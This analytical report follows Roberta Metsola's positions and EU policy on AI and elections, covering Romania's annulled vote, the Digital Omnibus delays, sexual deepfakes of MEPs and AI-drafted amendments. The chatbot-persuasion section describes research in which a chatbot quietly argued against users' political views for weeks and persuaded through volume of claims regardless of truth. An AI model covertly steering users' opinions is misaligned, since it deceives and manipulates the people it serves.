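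### Romania's annulled election

Six months later, on 6 December 2024, Romania's Constitutional Court annulled the first round of a presidential election and cancelled the run-off, in which voting had already begun abroad. Călin Georgescu, a far-right independent whom polls had placed far behind, had won the first round on 24 November with about 23% of the vote. On 4 December the outgoing president declassified intelligence documents on Georgescu's campaign. They alleged that some 25,000 TikTok accounts had become very active in the two weeks before the vote, and that one user had paid $381,000 to people promoting Georgescu, who had declared no campaign spending. The documents also said that TikTok had failed to label his videos as election material, which gave them an advantage over his rivals' videos.

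The documents gave good grounds to suspect coordinated, undeclared promotion. They compared the methods to Russia's but offered no public proof that Moscow had directed the campaign. Who was responsible became less clear later that month, when the Romanian outlet Snoop reported that the governing National Liberal Party had paid for a TikTok campaign that ended up helping Georgescu. The Venice Commission, the Council of Europe's advisory body on constitutional law, warned in January 2025 that a court should not annul an election on classified intelligence alone. The European Commission opened DSA proceedings against TikTok over its handling of election risks.

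In its ruling, the court mentioned the non-transparent use of artificial intelligence but did not identify a deepfake. The allegations concerned paid influencers, coordinated accounts and a recommender system that promoted their content. Such a system is AI in a broad sense and selects what millions of people see, but it does not fabricate content. The Romanian case is therefore strong evidence that manipulation on a platform can cause an electoral crisis, but it provides little evidence about AI-made content.

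### Persuasion by chatbot

AI forgeries were rare in June 2024 but have since become more sophisticated. In some 2025 elections, according to CETaS, the Turing Institute's security centre, people used AI to try to lower turnout, and false material planted online corrupted chatbots' answers. *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK* (2026) collected 112 cases, of which 58 misrepresented prominent politicians, usually through faked video or audio. AI can also influence voters without forgery, by arguing with them, and two studies from 2026 measured how well this works.

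*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human who was trying to persuade them, and rated it again. The conversations typically lasted 14 minutes. Compared with a chat about a non-political subject, AI moved opinion by about 13 points, champion debaters by 8.3 and professional canvassers by 6.9. In the fourth experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to charity. AI raised donations by 21 pence and canvassers by about 7 pence.

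Speed and volume seem to explain the AI's advantage. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. Replies with more factual claims tended to be more persuasive, whether or not the claims were true, and participants were very poor at noticing false ones.

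When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, typically ten months after the conversation, AI's effect among those who replied had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. An effect that fades can still matter in an election, because a campaign can talk to people in the last week.

The harder problem for a campaign is getting people to listen. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups. For eight weeks, the first used a chatbot that quietly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. The second used an ordinary chatbot, and the third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. The covert arguments shifted support for the policy by 1 percentage point. The single open conversation shifted it by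 21. (These points measure a yes-or-no answer, so they are not comparable with the 0-to-100 ratings in the other study.)

Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably exaggerate the danger, because a chatbot cannot make its users sit through a debate. But their covert chatbot had to wait for the subject to arise, and they tested one economic policy, not a choice between candidates. Their result also does not show what happens when voters choose to ask a chatbot about an election, as some did in June 2024.

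## Her position on AI rules after the vote, September 2024 to November 2026

In the months after the election, Metsola made two remarks about regulation, seven weeks apart, that seem to conflict. The first was in *EP president says balance key to EU migration policy* (2024), an interview published by the German broadcaster DW on 13 September. The interviewer asked about the disinformation she had seen on her son's phone before the vote. She said she had wondered whether it would influence his choices and whether his school had taught him to tell fact from fiction. If this was happening to a candidate's son, she worried about people who were "very far away from politics". Her answer, which did not mention AI, was to "[f]ix it with strong legislation" so that the EU could act against those trying to undermine its political system.

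On 31 October she told a banking conference in Madrid that the "jury's still out on whether we found this balance" in regulating AI, according to Schickler in *‘Era of government stability is over,’ says EU Parliament President*. She asked whether anyone could regulate something that was still growing and would "take over the way the world works". Europe might have the first law of its kind, she said, but if that law stifled innovation and creativity, "then we are restricting ourselves". She also wanted the EU to "stop and take stock" of its legislation more generally.

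The two remarks appear compatible, because a politician can want tough rules on political manipulation and light ones on software that sorts job applications. The first remark is about people who manipulate voters. The EU's main law against that is the DSA, which applies to platforms whether or not AI made the content. The second is about a general law on AI, most of which has nothing to do with elections.

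But the AI Act also contains election provisions, and Metsola had counted it among Europe's defences as recently as March 2024. Schickler's report of her doubts mentions no exception for those provisions. Her tone had also changed since June 2023, when she called the text balanced. None of the law's obligations applied until February 2025, so experience of it can't explain the change. The more likely reason is the one she was giving the bankers, that Europe's economy was falling behind America's.

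In a remark relevant to what happened later, she also said in the DW interview that "we can have the best laws on paper," but if nobody implemented them they would never work, and citizens would feel cheated. She was discussing migration, but she had already agreed with the interviewer that member states were reluctant to implement EU laws in general.

### From doubts to simplification

Over the next year Metsola spoke about cutting regulation, mostly without naming AI. The European Parliament's *Metsola calls to “re-launch Europe as a global power”* paraphrases a speech she gave in May 2025 as calling for a Europe with "less regulation and more innovation". On 1 October 2025 she told national leaders in Copenhagen that simplifying EU law would mean "more jobs, more stability and ultimately, more security". The examples in Parliament's summary, *Metsola to EU leaders*, include corporate sustainability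 reporting, investment and farming, but not the AI Act.

She returned to AI at the European Council of 19 March 2026. Her speech, given in full in *‘We must be an economic force to speak language of power’* (Metsola, 2026), opens its list of simplification measures with Parliament's forthcoming position on AI rules. She urged leaders not to "fall back on what is comfortable" and to revise requirements that no longer drove investment as they should. MaltaCEOs' *If Europe wants to lead we need to take risks* takes its headline from the same speech, but she made the remark about risks just after suggesting a European agency to fund disruptive technologies, and was not arguing for taking risks with AI safety.

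In a speech in June 2026, she told the leaders that Parliament and the Council had agreed on "simplifying rules on artificial intelligence", which she placed under competitiveness. She did not mention that the agreement also included a new ban on AI tools that undress people in photographs.

Her views on platform enforcement are harder to establish. In February 2025 the European Parliament (2025) replied to citizens who had written about X and the German election, citing a new special committee and a debate on 21 January about enforcing the DSA against foreign interference and biased algorithms. The reply was written on behalf of the institution and does not quote her. Neither of her 2026 speeches to the leaders mentions the DSA, disinformation or deepfakes, so it is unclear from them whether she wanted the Commission to be tougher on X or TikTok.

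### What the Digital Omnibus changed

In November 2025, the Commission proposed an amendment to the AI Act, known as the Digital Omnibus. The European Parliament adopted its negotiating position on 26 March 2026 by 569 votes to 45, with 23 abstentions. Negotiators reached a deal on 7 May, and the amendment took effect on 27 July, six days before most of the AI Act was due to apply.

The duty to disclose deepfakes has applied since 2 August 2026, as the Omnibus did not delay it. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, confirms that the postponement does not cover this duty, and the law firm Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) makes the same point in its title. The only concession was to give companies with generative systems already on the market four more months, until 2 December, to start marking their output.

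The change was larger for systems meant to influence elections. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) keeps them on the high-risk list but delays the obligations from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. National elections held before then will not have those safeguards, but the next European election, in 2029, should.

The high-risk rules, however, do not apply to a system that went on the market before the deadline unless its design changes significantly afterwards. The original AI Act already had this exemption, but the Omnibus moved the deadline, giving companies 16 more months to qualify for it. In November 2027, a company could launch software for persuading voters and go on selling it unchanged, without the documentation and risk controls required of a competitor that launches a month later. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by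 August 2030 regardless, but this would presumably not cover campaign software sold to parties.

The Omnibus strengthened enforcement relevant to elections by putting the Commission's AI Office in charge of supervising AI systems built into the largest platforms and search engines. National authorities could previously have had this role. The office can inspect companies, impose fines and demand daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily income or turnover. The platform's risk assessment under the DSA remains the starting point, so the same institution can examine both a chatbot and the social network that carries it.

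### The argument over delay

The regulation justifies the delay mainly by the lack of technical standards, which turn general duties, such as managing risk or keeping data accurate, into steps that an engineer can follow and an inspector can check. The standards were late, and so were the national authorities that were supposed to enforce the rules. Without the standards, companies would have had to guess how to comply, at greater cost. Arba Kokalari, a Parliament negotiator from Metsola's own political group, wanted "to give companies more time", according to the EPP Group's *Make it easier for EU companies to develop and use AI* (2026).

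Parliament gave its final approval on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to Pisonero Hernández's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*. The Greens and The Left thought the AI Act had not needed reopening and that the EU had "yielded to blackmail", although they welcomed the new ban. The liberal Renew group and several groups on the right complained that the changes did not go far enough. The industry lobby CCIA, whose members include Amazon, Apple and Google, had also asked for "bolder" action when the Commission published its proposal, according to Euronews' *European Commission delays full implementation of AI Act to 2027* (2025). A critic in the same report warned that a biased AI model could deny someone a loan without the person knowing.

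The case for delay is reasonable for the standards, since rules that nobody knows how to follow protect few people. It is weaker for the missing authorities. Governments had been slow to set up the bodies that the law required, and the EU responded by giving everyone more time. That is very close to the failure Metsola had complained about to DW. A later date also does not answer the question she raised in Madrid, because if the high-risk duties are badly balanced, most of them will still be badly balanced in December 2027.

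The delay probably matters little for election deepfakes, because general image and voice generators mostly fall outside the high-risk list. It matters more for chatbots built to argue with voters, which the postponed rules cover.

### Sexual deepfakes of MEPs

Metsola spoke directly about deepfakes when she opened the plenary session in Strasbourg on 5 October 2026, which she had not done in her reported warnings before the 2024 election. She told MEPs that "deepfake pornography websites" had targeted 60 members from across the political groups, publishing false and altered images, mainly of women. The Brussels Times' *European Parliament pressures EU states to enforce ban on 'nudifier' apps* (2026) quotes her as saying that violence against women, "online or offline, is intolerable and deplorable". She urged member states to enforce the ban on nudification apps that was due to apply from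 2 December.

The ban covers AI systems that produce realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexual activity, without explicit consent. It also covers systems that produce child sexual abuse material. A company may not sell a system intended to make such material, or a general image generator that lacks reasonable safeguards and that users can foreseeably and repeatedly use to make it. Using any AI system to make such material is also illegal. Cartoons and physically impossible bodies are exempt.

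Metsola's figure is close to one from a think tank, Agora Digitale Transformation. For *Targeted and Ignored* (2026), Shultz, Heumann and colleagues used Google's search tools to look for the names of 720 MEPs on 200 websites known for deepfake pornography, leaked pictures of celebrities or intrusive candid photographs. They searched between 26 and 30 September and did not download any of the images. They counted 50 MEPs as affected. Of these, 46 were women, or about one in six women in the Parliament.

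"Affected" covers very different things:

| What the search found | MEPs |
|---|---|
| A manipulated sexual image that was still online | 8 |
| A "gateway" page linking a nudification app beside the MEP's portrait or biography | 22 |
| An active page under the MEP's name, raw material, or a request in a forum | 11 |
| A search result whose content had gone or may never have existed | 37 |
| A search result left over from a website that had been removed | 26 |

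The rows add up to 104 because the same person can appear in several of them. Only the first row counts people the researchers found in a live fake, and all eight were women. Some of the leftover results may come from sites that used a politician's name to attract traffic. The audit therefore does not establish that sexual deepfakes of 50 MEPs exist.

The audit could also have missed some images, because a name search on 200 known sites won't find those shared in private chat groups or posted without a name. The Brussels Times does not explain where Metsola's 60 came from, so the difference could be due to another list of sites, a different date or a looser definition. If her figure was compiled the same way as the audit's, it doesn't show that 60 people have fake images of them online.

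Enforcing the ban should help most with the apps, but much of what the audit found would remain. The ban targets those who supply or use AI systems, so a gateway page that only links to an app may escape it. Shultz and colleagues want the ban to cover such pages explicitly, and want search engines to drop every result from a site once the authorities have seized it. Results from CFAKE, a site seized in June, still appeared for ten MEPs nearly four months later. The United States and Britain now require platforms to remove such images within 48 hours, while the EU has no fixed deadline.

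### Two kinds of harm to politics

A sexual deepfake of a politician and a forged recording of her buying votes may come from similar software, but they do damage in different ways. The recording works only if voters believe it, while the sexual image can humiliate her even when everyone knows it is fake, so a label would not help her much. It makes sense that EU law bans tools for making sexual deepfakes but only requires disclosure for most political deepfakes. A general ban on false depictions of politicians would cover a lot of satire.

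The two also affect different people. Deceptive content can keep voters at home, for example by giving them the wrong polling date, or turn them against a candidate for something she never did. Sexual abuse can affect a woman's decision about whether to stand at all, years before a campaign. Shultz and colleagues cite research by HateAid, an organisation that supports victims of online abuse, in which 22% of women politicians who had experienced digital violence had considered leaving politics completely. Digital violence includes much more than deepfakes, and the figure doesn't show how many women actually left. Still, if even a few do, voters lose candidates they might have chosen.

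The low counts of AI disinformation in June 2024 are a poor measure of this problem, because fact-checkers look for false claims that spread among voters and have no particular reason to search pornographic websites for the names of MEPs. Metsola's statement in October was about abuse and does not confirm that deepfakes deceived voters in 2024.

### AI in Parliament's own work

At an event in the Parliament on 4 November 2026, Metsola said that "drafting an amendment with the help of AI" cannot replace "constructive debate with a colleague" (Griera, 2026, *Metsola tells MEPs not to rely on AI when drafting laws*). She added that AI legal research cannot replace the judgement that hard decisions need (Stanciuc, 2026, *Roberta Metsola warns MEPs that AI cannot replace debate in EU lawmaking*). She also wanted people to know when lawmakers had used AI, so that voters could hold them to account.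 Her view on judgement is the most consistent part of her record on AI, since she had said in 2023 that judgement could not be made artificial.

Officials were concerned because the number of amendments written with AI had risen sharply, and some referred to laws that do not exist. Alessandro Chiocchetti, the secretary-general, described an MEP who had received wrong legal advice from an AI tool. Parliament's lawyers then needed two days to disprove it.

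MEPs do not have to disclose that AI helped them write an amendment, a question or a speech, though Parliament's staff have had to label such work since 2024. The administration is preparing guidelines that would ask MEPs to be open about using AI, keep sensitive files out of public tools and check everything before submitting it. Parliament may have to change its rules of procedure to make the guidelines binding.

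Disclosure would help voters understand how their representatives work, but someone would still have to look up the references to catch an invented law. If nearly every MEP ends up using AI for drafting, readers will learn very little from the labels on amendments. The checking rule seems more useful than the disclosure rule Metsola emphasised.

### Election defences in late 2026

In December 2024, the month Romania's presidential election was annulled, Parliament created a special committee on the European Democracy Shield, the EU's plans to protect elections and public debate. Tomas Tobé, a Swedish member of Metsola's political group, was its rapporteur and Nathalie Loiseau was its chair, according to the European Parliament's *Press conference* (2026). MEPs adopted the committee's report on 15 September 2026 by 420 votes to 220, with 26 abstentions.

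In *EE*, Πίπης (2026) writes for the Cypriot news site Philenews that the report calls for a European Centre for Democratic Resilience. The centre would be set up by a binding law, have its own budget and include every member state. The report also recommends that governments treat election systems as critical infrastructure. Large platforms would have to react faster to interference and to campaigns run by automated accounts, and the EU would act against malicious deepfakes and misleading political advertising. The report also calls for protection for women who stand for election, and it identifies Russia as the main external threat.

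Metsola called the vote a strong mandate for responding to new threats and said Parliament was standing up to Russia. She did not mention deepfakes in the statement that Πίπης quotes, much as in the spring of 2024. The mandate is political rather than legal, since Parliament cannot propose the laws itself. A third of the MEPs who took part voted against the report.

The Commission can act sooner through the DSA. On 10 November 2026 it published draft updates to its 2024 election guidelines for the largest platforms and search engines, and invited comments until 23 November. The Brussels Times' *New EU push targets AI-fuelled threats to election integrity* (2026) reports that the draft proposes measures on generative AI, safer recommender systems and better protection for candidates. The measures on recommender systems are relevant to the Romanian case.

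Like the 2024 version, the new guidelines will be advisory. The Commission could use them to press Google over search results that expose candidates to abuse, but the guidelines don't cover the small sites in the Agora audit.
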